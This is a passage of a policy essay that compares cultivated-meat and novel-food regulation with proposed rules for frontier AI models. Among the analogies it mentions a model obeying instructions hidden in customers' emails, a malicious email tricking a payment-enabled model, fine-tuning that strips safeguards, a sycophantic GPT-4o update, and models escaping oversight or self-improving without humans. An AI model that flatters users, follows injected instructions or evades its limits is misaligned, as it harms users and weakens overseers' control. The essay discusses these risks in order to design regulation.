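Writing for the Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, Toh (2026) also argues in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* that safeguards must cover risky uses out of public view as well as public releases. After the Hugging Face attack, U.S. Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add containment rules to the FRONTIER Act, a bill on advanced AI (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*).

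Some existing rules already cover a company's internal use of its models. California's SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments, normally every three months, but the state has no power to approve or refuse the use.

The EU's AI Act has an exemption much like Singapore's, for research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Developers must still notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the computation threshold, and signatories to the code of practice agree to assess risks throughout a model's life. The Commission may therefore learn about a model early, but its power to stop the developer from using the model internally is doubtful.

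### A wait before a model helps build its successor

Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days would apply at this stage (quoted in Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). A qualified agency could make the wait much longer. Amodei accepts that companies have long used AI for routine parts of AI research, such as writing code to filter data. He wants to prevent a chain in which each model builds its successor without any human involvement or understanding.

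Anthropic's own 14-day wait is much shorter. The company has also delayed pre-training, the first large stage of training, for its next model from November to January at the earliest so it can improve the safeguards, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself* (2026).

Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who wants Anthropic to stop building such systems, finds a 14-day wait absurd. He supposes that six more generations of models remain before one that nobody could stop, so six such waits would delay that model by only 84 days. The longer wait would delay it by 12 to 18 months.

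His calculation counts only the delay, but a wait also gives people time to examine the model, and fourteen days is short for that too. If the government's early access under the June order started on the same day as the wait and lasted the full 30 days, Anthropic could be using the model to build the next one while officials were still testing it.

The 14-day wait also covers only one use. During that time the model could still write ordinary software for the company and work on its internal systems, where it could do damage if it ignored its limits. The proposal addresses runaway self-improvement much better than it addresses incidents like those of the summer.

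### The case against regulating research

The June order rules out any mandatory licence for developing or releasing AI models. Leaving development unlicensed makes sense because a regulator needs test results to judge a model, and nobody can test a model without running it. Developers also train many versions, so a permit for each would hold up most experiments, including those meant to make models safer.

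Restrictions can also delay defensive work. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. If Anthropic had needed to spend a year getting permission to use the model, the flaw would probably have stayed there longer. Amodei opposes a pause in development partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

Another objection concerns power. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher, complained in a post quoted by Willison (2026) that Anthropic used its best model for its own frontier research while restricting others. Howard, who would rather not slow progress at all, argued that a company that really wanted to slow self-improvement would do the opposite and give everyone else the model. That would be reckless for a model like Mythos Preview, because criminals would get it too, but restricted release does give the company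 with the best model an advantage for as long as outsiders can't use it.

These arguments are strong against requiring a licence for research, but much weaker against containment rules. Biologists can study most organisms freely, yet an American laboratory that wants to keep anthrax bacteria must register with the government and follow security rules, because the bacteria can escape. This system is a better template than food approval for models with dangerous abilities.

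Under such a rule, a developer could train a model without permission. If tests showed that the model's hacking ability exceeded a set level, the developer could not give it access to the internet or important company systems until an outsider had checked the barriers around it. The check would take days rather than months, so it would delay research only slightly.

The wait before a model helps build its successor could end when the main safety tests are complete, but no sooner than 60 days. A fixed period alone is easier to enforce, but a developer could let it pass without running any tests.

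## Changes to a product and the time review takes

Firms usually change a product after a regulator first reviews it. A food company might switch to a cheaper growth medium, and an AI developer might train its model further or connect it to new software. Regulators therefore have to decide which changes need another review, and this decision matters more when reviews are slow.

### What an approval covers

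Approval in Singapore covers only the declared process, so a firm needs fresh approval before it imports or sells a version made with a changed process if the change may affect the original safety assessment. The Singapore Food Agency gives a new cell line and a new component of the culture medium as examples. A move to larger tanks can also require fresh approval if it forces the firm to alter its ingredients or methods. Eat Just's chicken appears twice on Singapore's list for this reason, once for the original and once for a version grown without serum.

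The agency does not ask for periodic updates, so it relies on the firm to recognise when a change matters. A firm that buys the same growth factor from a new supplier may think it has changed nothing.

In Singapore, one firm's approval does not cover a competitor's similar product, because the competitor may use entirely different cells and culture media. EU authorisations are normally open to any firm whose food matches the entry on the list, though an applicant that relied on its own unpublished data can get five years of exclusive use. Because the entries are narrow, they also exclude some similar products. Limiting approval to one firm's product carries over to AI easily, since nobody proposes that a review of Claude should cover Gemini.

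### Changes after the FDA's letter

The FDA's 2022 letter to Upside Foods covered chicken made by the process in the company's file. On 17 February 2023, Upside told the agency about two more substances it used in production. One is a nutrient that closely resembles a substance already in the file, and cells break both down the same way. The other is common in food at much higher levels than Upside's use would leave in the chicken. The FDA replied 55 days later that it still had no questions. The public doesn't know what the substances are, because the details are in a confidential appendix.

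In October 2023 Upside filed tighter limits for heavy metals. It cut the limit for arsenic from 1,000 parts per billion to 20, and the limit for mercury from 2,000 to 10. Lead averaged 13.3 parts per billion in batches grown with serum and 47.6 in batches grown without it, so Upside lowered its lead limit to 75 for the serum process and kept the limit for the serum-free process at 100, the international maximum for poultry. After four rounds of clarification, the FDA again had no questions. The review of these stricter limits took 406 days, almost as long as the original review.

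The lead results are a good reason to check even changes that seem purely beneficial, such as removing serum, which can carry animal viruses. Upside was still using serum at the time and said it would notify the agency when it stopped.

Seven weeks after its FDA letter, Believer Meats (2025) reported that it had removed a soy-derived enzyme from its medium, a change that looked even more harmless. Tests had found no soy protein in the washed cells, but the company had planned to label the chicken "Contains: Soy" as a precaution. Without the enzyme, it could drop the warning, which people with soy allergies rely on, so the FDA had reason to want to know about the change.

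### The L-tryptophan outbreak

In the 1980s many Americans took L-tryptophan, an amino acid sold as a food supplement, for insomnia, depression and premenstrual symptoms. In October 1989 doctors identified three L-tryptophan users with severe muscle pain and very high counts of eosinophils, a type of white blood cell.

*Eosinophilia-Myalgia Syndrome and L-Tryptophan-Containing Products* (1989), a report by the CDC, the US public health agency, describes how state health departments then compared patients with healthy people. In New Mexico, all 12 patients had taken L-tryptophan, compared with 2 of 24 healthy people of similar age from the same neighbourhoods. The groups did not differ significantly on 32 other possible causes. In Oregon, investigators compared patients with other users of the supplement, found by random telephone calls. Of the 29 patients, 14 had taken tablets from a single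 lot of 4,500 bottles, while only 2 of the 32 other users had. This suggested that something was wrong with particular tablets.

The FDA warned the public on 11 November and began a nationwide recall later that month, after which new cases almost stopped. In *Eosinophilia-myalgia syndrome*, Auerbach and Falk (1991) counted 1,541 reported cases by December 1990 but thought the true number was probably several times higher. *Structure determination of disease associated peak AAA from L-Tryptophan* (Klarskov, Gagnon and colleagues, 2017) reports at least 36 deaths in the United States.

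Belongia, Hedberg and colleagues (1990), in *An investigation of the cause of the eosinophilia-myalgia syndrome*, traced the tablets to their source. They found that 29 of the 30 patients whose supplier they could identify had taken L-tryptophan from the Japanese firm Showa Denko, compared with 21 of 35 healthy users. The company made it by fermentation with bacteria. It had introduced a new bacterial strain and reduced the powdered carbon in a purification step. Both changes were more common in the lots that patients had taken, but the company had often made them together, so the researchers could not tell which was responsible. The link between the new strain and the illness was also statistically weak.

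Lots used by patients were more likely than other lots to contain a contaminant called peak E, named for its peak on a chromatogram. CDC's *Analysis of L-Tryptophan for the Etiology of Eosinophilia-Myalgia Syndrome* put it at about 0.01% of a typical suspect lot, so someone who took 2 grams a day would have swallowed about 0.2 milligrams of it. A 99% purity requirement for L-tryptophan would not have kept it out.

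The cause is still disputed. Peak E may have caused the illness or only accompanied something else that did. Chemists found more than 60 contaminants and linked six to the illness, but did not work out the structure of the last of the six until 2017. Some patients also fell ill before the company changed its process. Auerbach and Falk thought the contaminant might have been present earlier in smaller amounts. Smith and Garrett (2005), in *A heretofore undisclosed crux of eosinophilia-myalgia syndrome*, reject the view that one manufacturer's impurity caused the illness and blame the body's failure to break down histamine. Their theory fits the early cases and the effect of the recall, which removed every brand. It explains the Oregon lot and the 29 patients out of 30 less well.

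A rule like Singapore's would have made the company report both changes. A chemical comparison would probably have shown the contaminant, whose level rose sharply between March and June 1989. A reviewer might still not have stopped sales, because nobody knew that the contaminant might be harmful. The outbreak is stronger evidence for two easier practices: keeping samples and records of every lot, which let investigators find the manufacturer quickly, and avoiding two changes at once.

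### How long food reviews take

| Review | Official limit or estimate | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore, cultivated meat | 9–12 months from a complete file | About 46 months for Aleph Farms' beef |
| FDA consultation, Upside | None | 411 days, from 1 October 2021 to 16 November 2022 |
| FDA consultation, Good Meat | None | 381 days, from 4 March 2022 to 20 March 2023 |
| EU, new novel food | 9 months for EFSA and 7 for the Commission | 35.7 months on average |
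| EU, change to an authorised novel food | Depends on whether EFSA must assess it | 18.7 months on average |

The EU averages come from *Analysis of trends and allergenicity risk assessments in novel food approvals* (Yue, Verhoeckx and colleagues, 2025), which covers all 117 approvals from 2018 to 2023. The official limits exclude any time when EFSA is waiting for data. Singapore's estimate likewise assumes that reviewers have no questions, which the agency admits is generally not the case.

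*The novel food evaluation process delays access to food innovation* (Le Bloch, Rouault and colleagues, 2025) breaks the European wait into stages. An application took 937 days on average to reach a published EFSA opinion. About 299 of those days went on checking that the file was valid, before the scientific assessment began. The assessment then took 629 days, and applicants spent about 353 of those answering EFSA's questions. That left EFSA about 276 days, almost exactly the nine months the law allows.

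Le Bloch and colleagues, who work for FoodChain ID, a company that sells services to food companies, think the system may be too burdensome. They note that 87% of the opinions were favourable, but this is a weak argument because companies with doubtful products may not apply, and others fix problems during the review. EFSA failed 8 of the 91 foods on safety grounds, which is a lot for products that companies wanted to sell. In NutraIngredients' *Long delays in novel food approvals put Europe at risk* (2025), EFSA said the analysis gave too little weight to the agency's requests for missing data. The study's figures support EFSA on this point, though they don't justify the ten months of preliminary checks.

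The averages probably understate the wait because they leave out unfinished applications, which are disproportionately the slow ones. The French firm Gourmey applied in July 2024 to sell cultivated duck in the EU, and the Dutch firm Mosa Meat applied in January 2025 to sell cultivated beef fat. Neither product had been authorised by February 2026. At the average pace, EFSA would publish its opinions in about February and August 2027, respectively, and the member states would vote some months later.

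Changes to approved foods took 18.7 months on average to review, about half as long as new foods. Yue and colleagues found that two-thirds of the approved changes needed no new EFSA opinion, usually because the change was unlikely to affect consumers' health. Le Bloch and colleagues complain that the Commission sends even minor changes to EFSA, but they studied only applications that had reached EFSA, so they would not have seen the changes that were never sent there. The average is still remarkably long given that most changes needed no new scientific assessment, so much of the delay must come from paperwork and voting.

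### Models that change every few weeks

Google released four models in seven weeks in autumn 2026, according to the testing firm Artificial Analysis in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). The average number of models under review equals the release rate multiplied by the length of each review. At Google's pace, a 30-day review would put two or three of its models under review at any time, a 90-day review about seven, and a review as long as Upside's 34. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 five months after Fable 5, so a review of Fable 5 as long as Upside's would have ended more than eight months after Fable 5.2 came out.

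AI reviews could be faster than novel food reviews. Food companies take 130 days on average to answer one EFSA request, partly because a new feeding study takes months, while an AI developer can rerun most tests overnight. The slowest part is having skilled people try to break the safeguards, which takes weeks. Reviewers could also start before training ends, much as Singapore invites firms to submit a dossier in phases. The 30 days in the US order would then be tight but workable for a new model, and Amodei's 60 to 90 days would be comfortable.

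Changes after release are harder to keep up with. Developers train a released model further, replace its safeguards and give it new tools, often without changing its name. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it had made the model flatter users and agree with them too readily. OpenAI said several changes had each looked beneficial but had probably caused the problem in combination. Its standard tests had looked good, although some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off. As with L-tryptophan, the company had made several changes at once and nobody was measuring what went wrong. Unlike the L-tryptophan manufacturer, OpenAI could restore the old version for everyone within a day or so.

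### Rules that already cover changes

The EU's code of practice for AI requires a signatory to update its report to the AI Office when it has reason to think that its case for accepting a model's risks no longer holds. The code's examples of changes that could give it such a reason include further training and access to new tools. If the signatory makes the change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before it releases the changed model. It must also update the report on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

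This is close to Singapore's rule and has the same weakness, because the developer decides whether its own case still holds. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model also takes on a developer's duties if the modification uses more than a third as much computation as the original training did.

The FDA has a different solution for medical devices that contain AI. Since December 2022, US law has let a manufacturer submit a predetermined change control plan with its application. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer expects to make, how it will test each one, and what could go wrong. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. For example, it could retrain software that looks for tumours in scans on images from a new type of scanner, provided accuracy stays above the agreed level.

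The device plans work because the software does one job and the manufacturer can measure how well it does that job. A general-purpose model has no single measure of success, so a plan for one would have to rely on a set of safety tests. The idea is still useful for routine changes, which make up most of what developers do.

### One review for a family of models

A workable scheme would fully review each new base model together with a specific set of safeguards and tools. The developer could then release derivatives after a short notice period, unless the change was on a published list of exceptions. A derivative would start from the reviewed model's parameters and add little training. The EU's limit of a third of the original model's training compute seems too generous, since developers now get large improvements from much less extra training, and a tenth would be safer.

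| Change to a reviewed model | What happens |
|---|---|
| Stronger safeguards or an urgent repair | Immediate release, with a notice within days |
| Routine further training | Notice ten days before release, with test results |
| A clear rise on any test of dangerous ability | Review reopens for that danger |
| Weaker safeguards, or access for users whom the reviewers did not consider | Review reopens for misuse |
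| New power to act, such as spending money or running code on outside systems | Review reopens for harm the model could cause while unsupervised |
| Publication of the model's parameters | Full review |

The notice would compare the derivative's safety results with those of the reviewed base model, not the latest version, so that small increases in risk could not add up unnoticed. The release would go ahead after ten days unless the reviewer objected. This default matters because EU officials take a long time over changes that need no scientific assessment.

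If Google's four models were one base model and three derivatives, they would need 60 days of review in total instead of 120. This would tempt developers to call every new model a derivative. The limit on extra training would make that harder, and a large fine for a false notice would help deter it.

Urgent repairs have to come before review. If a jailbreak is spreading online, a developer should not have to wait ten days to block it, even though a hurried repair may make the model refuse some harmless requests. Weakening the safeguards again afterwards would require a review.

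### A fine-tuned model and a new tool

A hospital might fine-tune a reviewed model, which means training it further on a small set of examples, so that it writes discharge letters in the hospital's style. With so little training, the model would easily qualify as a derivative. But in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng, Xie and colleagues (2023) removed many of the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with only ten harmful examples, at a cost of less than 20 cents. Ordinary, harmless training data also weakened the safeguards, though less.

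The amount of training is therefore a poor guide to risk, so the scheme relies on test results instead. The hospital can use the letter writer if it refuses dangerous requests as reliably as the base model does; otherwise, the review reopens. A developer with thousands of such customers could not file a notice for each, so this is the best use for an FDA-style plan. The reviewer would approve one set of automatic tests, and the developer would run them on every fine-tuned copy before the customer could use it. The plan would not work for open-weight models, because anyone can fine-tune those without the developer's involvement.

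A developer might leave a model unchanged but give it a tool that can send emails and make purchases. A rule that applied only to changes in the model's parameters would not cover this. Singapore's rule about new food categories is a better guide because it requires fresh approval even when the ingredient is identical. The tool likewise gives an unchanged model more ways to do harm.

If a developer gave an approved model a tool for making payments, the review would reopen only for the new risks. Reviewers would test whether the model stays within its spending limit and whether a malicious email can trick it into sending money to a stranger. They would not need to repeat the tests of its knowledge of biology unless the tool could also order laboratory supplies. A tool that only reads the user's calendar would need only a notice.

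Customers also connect models to their own tools, which the developer may never hear about. Reviewers could test the base model in the first review with the most powerful tools that customers can attach. That review would take more work, but later tools would often fall within what the reviewers had already tested, so fewer of them would reopen the review.

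## Division of authority among agencies, states and countries

A rule about which changes reopen a review works only if everyone knows who conducts the review. In the United States, two federal agencies share the review of cultivated meat, and several states ban the product regardless of what those agencies decide. Most other countries make their own decisions. Even more authorities have a say over AI models, and they have agreed on much less.

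### The handover from the FDA to the USDA

The FDA regulates most American food, while the USDA inspects meat and poultry. Chicken grown in a tank could fall under either agency, so jurisdiction became "a hotly debated topic", according to FDA Law Blog's *USDA and FDA Publish the Terms of Their Joint Regulation*. The agencies announced a compromise in November 2018 and signed a formal agreement on 7 March 2019.

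Under the agreement, the FDA oversees everything up to harvest, including the cell banks, the growth medium and the tanks. The USDA then inspects the harvest, processing and packaging, and must approve the label before the firm can use it. This handover applies only to animals whose meat needs the USDA's mark of inspection. The FDA oversees seafood throughout, except catfish, which Congress assigned to the USDA in 2008.

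Harvest is a good point to change regulators because its timing is clear. A firm harvests each batch once, in a known room, and the cells never go back into the tank. The hazards also change at that point. Before harvest, they are viruses, altered cells and residues of the medium, and regulators need cell biologists and toxicologists to assess them. Afterwards, the cells are a raw material like any other meat, and the hazards are dirty equipment, poor chilling and wrong labels, which USDA inspectors already look for every day in ordinary poultry plants.

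The agreement is also meant to keep problems from being overlooked when responsibility is split between the two agencies. Neither may inspect what only the other regulates, so each has to rely on the other's findings. If one finds a fault that could make the food unsafe, it must tell the other. At harvest, the FDA gives the USDA the information it needs to decide whether the cells can be made into meat that carries the USDA's mark. Each agency also named a contact person. The FDA's was Jeremiah Fasano, who later wrote its memo on Upside's chicken.

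The agreement creates no enforceable duties and depends on both agencies' budgets, and either agency can leave with 60 days' notice. It has still lasted more than seven years, probably because neither agency wants to take on the other's half of the work.

### What the split cost firms

Upside received its USDA grant of inspection on 21 June 2023, 217 days after the FDA's letter. Good Meat received its grant the same day, 93 days after its own letter. The USDA also issued instructions to its inspectors that day, so Upside probably spent part of the seven months waiting for the USDA to get ready. Wildtype's salmon needed only FDA review and was on a restaurant menu in Portland, Oregon, within weeks of the company's letter. Some of this difference is not due to the split between the FDA and USDA, because any new poultry plant needs a grant of inspection.

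Labelling has taken longer. In the 2019 agreement, the two agencies promised joint principles for labelling similar products consistently. The FDA asked the public in 2020 what to call seafood grown from cells, and the USDA asked the same about meat and poultry in 2021. The USDA has since approved labels one at a time, such as "cell-cultivated chicken" for Upside and Good Meat, but it has not finished a general rule. A firm can therefore sell its product, but it can't be sure that the name it has printed on its packages and advertised will still be allowed in a few years.

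### State bans

Federal clearance doesn't guarantee that a firm can sell its product in every state. Florida became the first state to ban cultivated meat in 2024 (National Agricultural Law Center, *Eleventh Circuit Takes Up Florida's Ban on Cell-Cultured Meat*), and Alabama followed within days. By the end of 2025, Mississippi, Montana and Nebraska had also banned it, and Indiana and Texas had each imposed a two-year moratorium on sales.

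Florida makes it a crime to sell or distribute cultivated meat, or to manufacture it for sale. The state can fine a restaurant up to $5,000 per violation and revoke its permit. The law's supporters called the product experimental and said it threatened Florida's farmers. No Florida agency had found anything wrong with the chicken that the FDA and USDA had cleared.

Upside sued, arguing mainly that federal law preempts, or overrides, Florida's ban. The Poultry Products Inspection Act of 1957 forbids states to add their own requirements on a federally inspected plant's "premises, facilities and operations" or on its ingredients. The Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected the argument in March 2026 in *Upside Foods Inc v. Commissioner, Florida Department of Agriculture and Consumer Services*. It reasoned that Florida had banned a product without telling Upside how to make it. Other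 appeals courts had already upheld state bans on horsemeat and on foie gras from force-fed birds for similar reasons.

Upside relied on a 2012 case in which the Supreme Court struck down a California law about pigs too ill to walk. That law let slaughterhouses sell pork but regulated how they treated those pigs inside the plant. The Eleventh Circuit thought Florida's law would look more like California's if it had specified, for example, how Upside must harvest its cells.

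Florida may ban Upside's chicken, but if it allowed the chicken, it could not require an extra test at the plant. This is odd but probably the correct reading of the statute, because Congress wanted to spare meat companies fifty different sets of factory rules, and a ban doesn't create any factory rules.

The judges also avoided deciding whether cultivated chicken is a "poultry product". The statute defines a poultry product as part of a carcass or something made from one, and Florida argued that Upside's meat had never been part of a living chicken. If a later court agreed, the USDA would lose its legal basis for inspecting the product, and the FDA would presumably have to oversee the whole process. Britain has avoided part of this problem because the Food Standards Agency says that cell-cultivated products count as products of animal origin, even though they are not legally meat.

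Upside's one remaining claim rests on the dormant Commerce Clause, the principle that the US Constitution limits states' power to discriminate against trade from other states. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Florida (2025) let that claim continue when it dismissed the others. According to DTN's *Florida Lab Meat Ban Survives Appeal* (2026), the appeals court gave the lower court no instructions on how to proceed. Upside and Wildtype have also sued Texas.

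These suits face a difficult precedent. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small pens, although nearly all the pork sold there came from other states. Upside's best reply is that Florida's lawmakers openly wanted to protect local farmers from a competitor, whereas California applied its rule to all pork. But Florida also bans producing cultivated meat in the state, which weakens the claim that it discriminates against outsiders. Protein Report's *Florida cell-cultured meat ban survives federal preemption challenge* (2026) predicts that the preemption ruling will embolden other states.

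### Italy's ban and EU law

In December 2023, Italy banned the production and sale of food grown from vertebrate cells, with fines of €10,000 to €60,000. The sales ban has little immediate effect because nobody may sell cultivated meat in any member state until the EU authorises it.

Italy's law may not be enforceable. EU countries must notify the Commission of draft rules that could obstruct trade, then wait so that other countries can object. Italy notified its draft, withdrew it, and passed the law. In January 2024 the Commission said that Italy had passed it before the waiting period ended, and pointed to rulings under which national courts can refuse to apply such a law.

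Italy's ban on cultivated meat would be harder to defend if the EU authorised such a product. An authorisation covers the whole Union, so Italy would need a justification such as new evidence of a danger to health, and even then EU food law would allow it only temporary emergency measures. Italy has more power before authorisation, when it can vote on the decision.

Florida, by contrast, has no vote on the FDA's conclusion but can ban the food afterwards. The European arrangement is better for firms in one respect, because governments must object before a company has built a supply chain. But a government that objects can help block sales in countries that want the product.

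### Using another country's assessment

Singapore asks applicants for any safety assessments by foreign regulators but still makes its own. Aleph Farms, for example, had Israel's approval by early 2024 but waited until July 2026 for Singapore's.

Canada's health department and Food Standards Australia New Zealand have an arrangement for genetically modified foods in which one does the assessment and the other reviews it. Each still decides for its own market. This saves effort, but the second agency is less likely to notice something the first missed than if it had started from the raw data.

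Firms choose where to apply first. Eat Just, a Californian company, sold chicken in Singapore more than two years before it could in California. Vow, an Australian company, had its quail approved in Singapore 15 months before it was approved in Australia. Approval in Singapore opens only Singapore's market, so this choice rewards the most lenient regulator less than one might expect. If Singapore's reviewers made a mistake, the product would not reach Australian shops, and FSANZ could learn from it.

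### Britain's exception from EU food rules

The EU and the UK announced an agreement on 20 November 2026 under which the UK will follow EU food safety rules from 1 March 2028, subject to both sides' procedures. The British Agriculture Bureau's *EU-UK SPS Deal* (2026) explains that most routine border checks on food will end. The UK will also get access to EFSA and an early say on new rules.

In June the British government's guidance *Food manufacturing, processing and standards* said that EU authorisations would replace British ones, including those for novel foods. A firm could therefore have spent years on a British application and then lost the approval in 2028 unless the EU had also approved its product. Green Queen's *UK Food Standards Agency Publishes New Guidance for Cultivated Meat Approvals* warned during the negotiations that the deal with the EU could jeopardise approvals.

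Astley (2026), in *EU-UK reset agreement grants exemption for cultivated meat and precision fermentation*, reports that the final deal exempts cultivated meat and foods made by advanced fermentation from the common rules, so the UK will keep responsibility for assessing them. Astley writes for the Good Food Institute Europe, which lobbies for these foods. The European Commission's *Agreement Between the European Union and the United Kingdom*, still a draft, provides for areas "specifically excepted" from the common rules. But the government's list of affected laws, *SPS Agreement*, includes the EU novel foods regulation without mentioning any exception, so firms don't yet have a simple official statement of what the exception covers.

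The exception makes sense for Britain, which has paid for a programme to learn how to assess these products. Without it, the decision would have gone to a committee in which Italy has a vote and Britain does not. The exception will be harder to enforce once lorries cross the Channel without routine checks, because a product that is legal in Britain could be illegal in France. Northern Ireland is a further complication, because firms that want to sell regulated products there should apply to the EU, according to a Food Standards Agency bulletin.

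### Who is responsible for AI models

Several US federal offices share responsibility for frontier models. CAISI, in the Commerce Department, tests them, and a different Commerce bureau handles export controls. The Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Department of Homeland Security are responsible for the June order's classified benchmark. The Office of the National Cyber Director, in the White House, coordinates federal cybersecurity policy.

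No published document divides responsibility among these offices as the 2019 agreement between the FDA and USDA does for food. The Fable episode, in which officials reassured Anthropic and the White House then blocked its model, is roughly what one would expect without such a document. A similar agreement could have required whoever received the jailbreak claim to take it first to the people who had tested the model, who were best placed to check it, though it would not have stopped the White House from acting on the claim.

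California, New York and Illinois have their own frontier laws. So far these laws conflict very little, because their definitions are similar. Developers still worry about what the other forty-seven states might pass. The industry and the Trump administration have tried to override state AI laws in general. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an order that set up a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws.

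An executive order can't cancel a state law, so the task force has to persuade judges, and the cultivated meat cases suggest this will be hard. Upside lost its preemption claim even though a detailed federal poultry law expressly limits the states. Congress has passed no comparable law on the safety of frontier models, so a state law has much less to conflict with. The task force's other main argument, that state AI laws interfere with trade between states, resembles Upside's remaining claim. A law that requires a safety report from every large developer, wherever it is based, seems easier to defend than one meant to protect a state's own ranchers.

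Congress is therefore the most likely source of any override, and the poultry law would be quite a good template. There is a real case for a single national rule, because an AI model is the same in every state and a developer can't sensibly write three versions of one safety report. But the poultry law prevents states from adding rules on subjects that federal inspectors already cover, whereas an override of state AI rules without federal duties would leave nothing in their place.

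The EU divides authority more clearly. The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models, and national authorities supervise most of the systems that companies build with them, such as software that screens job applicants. If the same company makes the model and the system, the AI Office can supervise both. If a national authority can't get the information it needs about the underlying model from the company, it can ask the AI Office for help.

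### Looking for a handover point in AI

An AI equivalent of harvest would be a definite moment when the hazards change and another body is better qualified to take over. There are three obvious candidates.

| Possible handover | Who could act before it | Who could act after it | What falls between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of training | A body that checks containment and security | CAISI, the AI Security Institute (AISI) or the AI Office | Models that go back for more training |
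| Release | The same testers | Sector regulators, state attorneys general, export control officials | Internal use, and releases to selected partners |
| Use in a regulated sector | Whoever reviews the model in general | Medical device, banking or aviation regulators | Uses that belong to no sector, such as hacking |

The end of training would be the worst point to change regulators, although it seems most like harvest. Developers keep training models after release, so the same model would pass back and forth between regulators. Developers could also influence which regulator was in charge by choosing when to call training finished.

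Release is easier to identify, because the developer announces a date and most existing laws already refer to it. But a regulator whose authority began at release would have had no role in the Hugging Face break-in until after the damage. Restricted releases also make the date less clear. Anthropic's partners used Mythos Preview for two months before the public could use a related model. After an open-weight model is released, a regulator may have nobody to give an order to.

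Oversight of AI used in a regulated sector most closely matches the second half of the food arrangement. The FDA already reviews medical software and bank supervisors already examine how banks manage risk, so they can recognize a dangerous mistake in their field, much as USDA inspectors can recognize a dirty poultry plant. The British government relies mainly on sector regulators. This approach doesn't cover someone who uses a general chatbot to plan a cyberattack, because no sector regulator is responsible for criminals. A medical regulator also lacks the staff and access to find out whether the model underneath a diagnostic tool hides its mistakes.

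Authority should therefore be divided by subject rather than by date. One national body could be responsible for the model itself from the first large training run onwards, including its dangerous abilities, its safeguards and the barriers around it. Sector regulators would be responsible for how hospitals and banks use it. The EU has roughly chosen this arrangement, although its AI Office has much less power over a model before it goes on the market than afterwards.

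Such a division needs the 2019 agreement's rules on sharing information even more than food regulation does, because the two bodies would work at the same time. Suppose a bank examiner discovers that a model obeys instructions hidden in customers' emails. The fault probably affects every company that uses the model, so the examiner should have to tell the model's reviewer at once. A medical regulator, in turn, needs to hear from the reviewer when a developer is about to replace the model inside a diagnostic tool. The rule against repeating the other agency's inspections would also save time. For example, a hospital that buys a reviewed model should not have to show again that the model won't help anyone make a nerve agent.

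### When one country's refusal protects its people

Florida's ban makes cultivated chicken hard to buy there, so if the chicken turned out to be harmful, Floridians would be safer than Californians. A state ban on an AI model would protect them much less. If a thousand people around the world would use a model for cyberattacks and ten of them live in Florida, a perfectly enforced state ban would stop those ten, but the other 990 could still attack a hospital in Miami.

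Some people would get around even the ban on local users. In the spring of 2023 Italy's data protection authority objected to how OpenAI handled personal data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that the output of Italian programmers on GitHub, a site for sharing code, fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered, while more people in Italy used tools that bypass such blocks.

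As with food, national refusal makes sense for harms to the user. Italy wanted to protect Italians' data, and OpenAI changed its privacy notices and added an age check to get back into the market. A country could similarly refuse a chatbot that gives children dangerous advice, and most children there would be better off. Refusal fails for hacking, weapons and models that escape control, the harms that most of the frontier laws address.

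For those harms, the most important government is that of the country where the developer and its computers are. If the United States refused to approve an American model, it could stop the model for everyone, at least until someone elsewhere built an equivalent. Cultivated meat is very different, because the regulator in the country where the food is eaten has the decisive power. British officials may know exactly what is wrong with an American model and still be able to protect British hospitals only by persuading the US government or the developer to act.

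Countries therefore have more reason to share reviews of AI models than of food. Singapore's practice would be a reasonable start, with each government reading the others' test results before making its own decision. CAISI and AISI have already tested a model together, and both belong to an international network of government testing bodies set up in 2024. Letting one country's tests replace all the others would be unwise, because AI tests are less reliable than food tests, and a second team may find a way around the safeguards that the first one missed.

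Secrecy is the main practical obstacle to sharing reviews between countries. The United States can't easily share the results of a classified benchmark, and a developer may not want its report to the EU's AI Office to reach a government that its competitors advise. Food regulators ask for a firm's consent before sharing its trade secrets. An AI law could make it normal for developers, when they file a report, to consent to sharing it with a short list of named foreign testers, so that a developer would have to explain a refusal.

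Britain has made the most ambitious proposal so far. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His office said Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

The G20 is a sensible place to seek agreement because its members include the United States and China, which together build nearly all frontier models. A joint review by Britain, the EU and the United States alone could examine a Chinese open-weight model only after its release, when anyone could already have downloaded it. But the G20 is so diverse that it will probably agree only on general principles. Even the EU and the UK, neighbours with nearly identical food laws, could not settle on one assessment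 of cultivated chicken. It would be more useful for a few governments to exchange AI test results before release, and the Compact's section on independent checks could include a procedure for this.

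## Monitoring and withdrawal after sale

Reviewers approve a food based on a forecast of how much people will eat and how it will affect them. Monitoring after the food goes on sale helps show whether the forecast was right, and a recall limits the damage if the forecast was wrong. AI developers can monitor how people use their models far more closely than food regulators can monitor what people eat, but some developers release models in a form that nobody can recall.

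### What food sellers must do after approval

Article 24 of the EU's *Regulation (EU) 2015/2283* (2015) allows the Commission to require post-market monitoring of a novel food for food safety reasons, after considering EFSA's opinion. Article 25 requires every seller to tell the Commission immediately about new scientific or technical information that might affect the safety assessment, and about any ban or restriction in a non-EU country where it sells the food.

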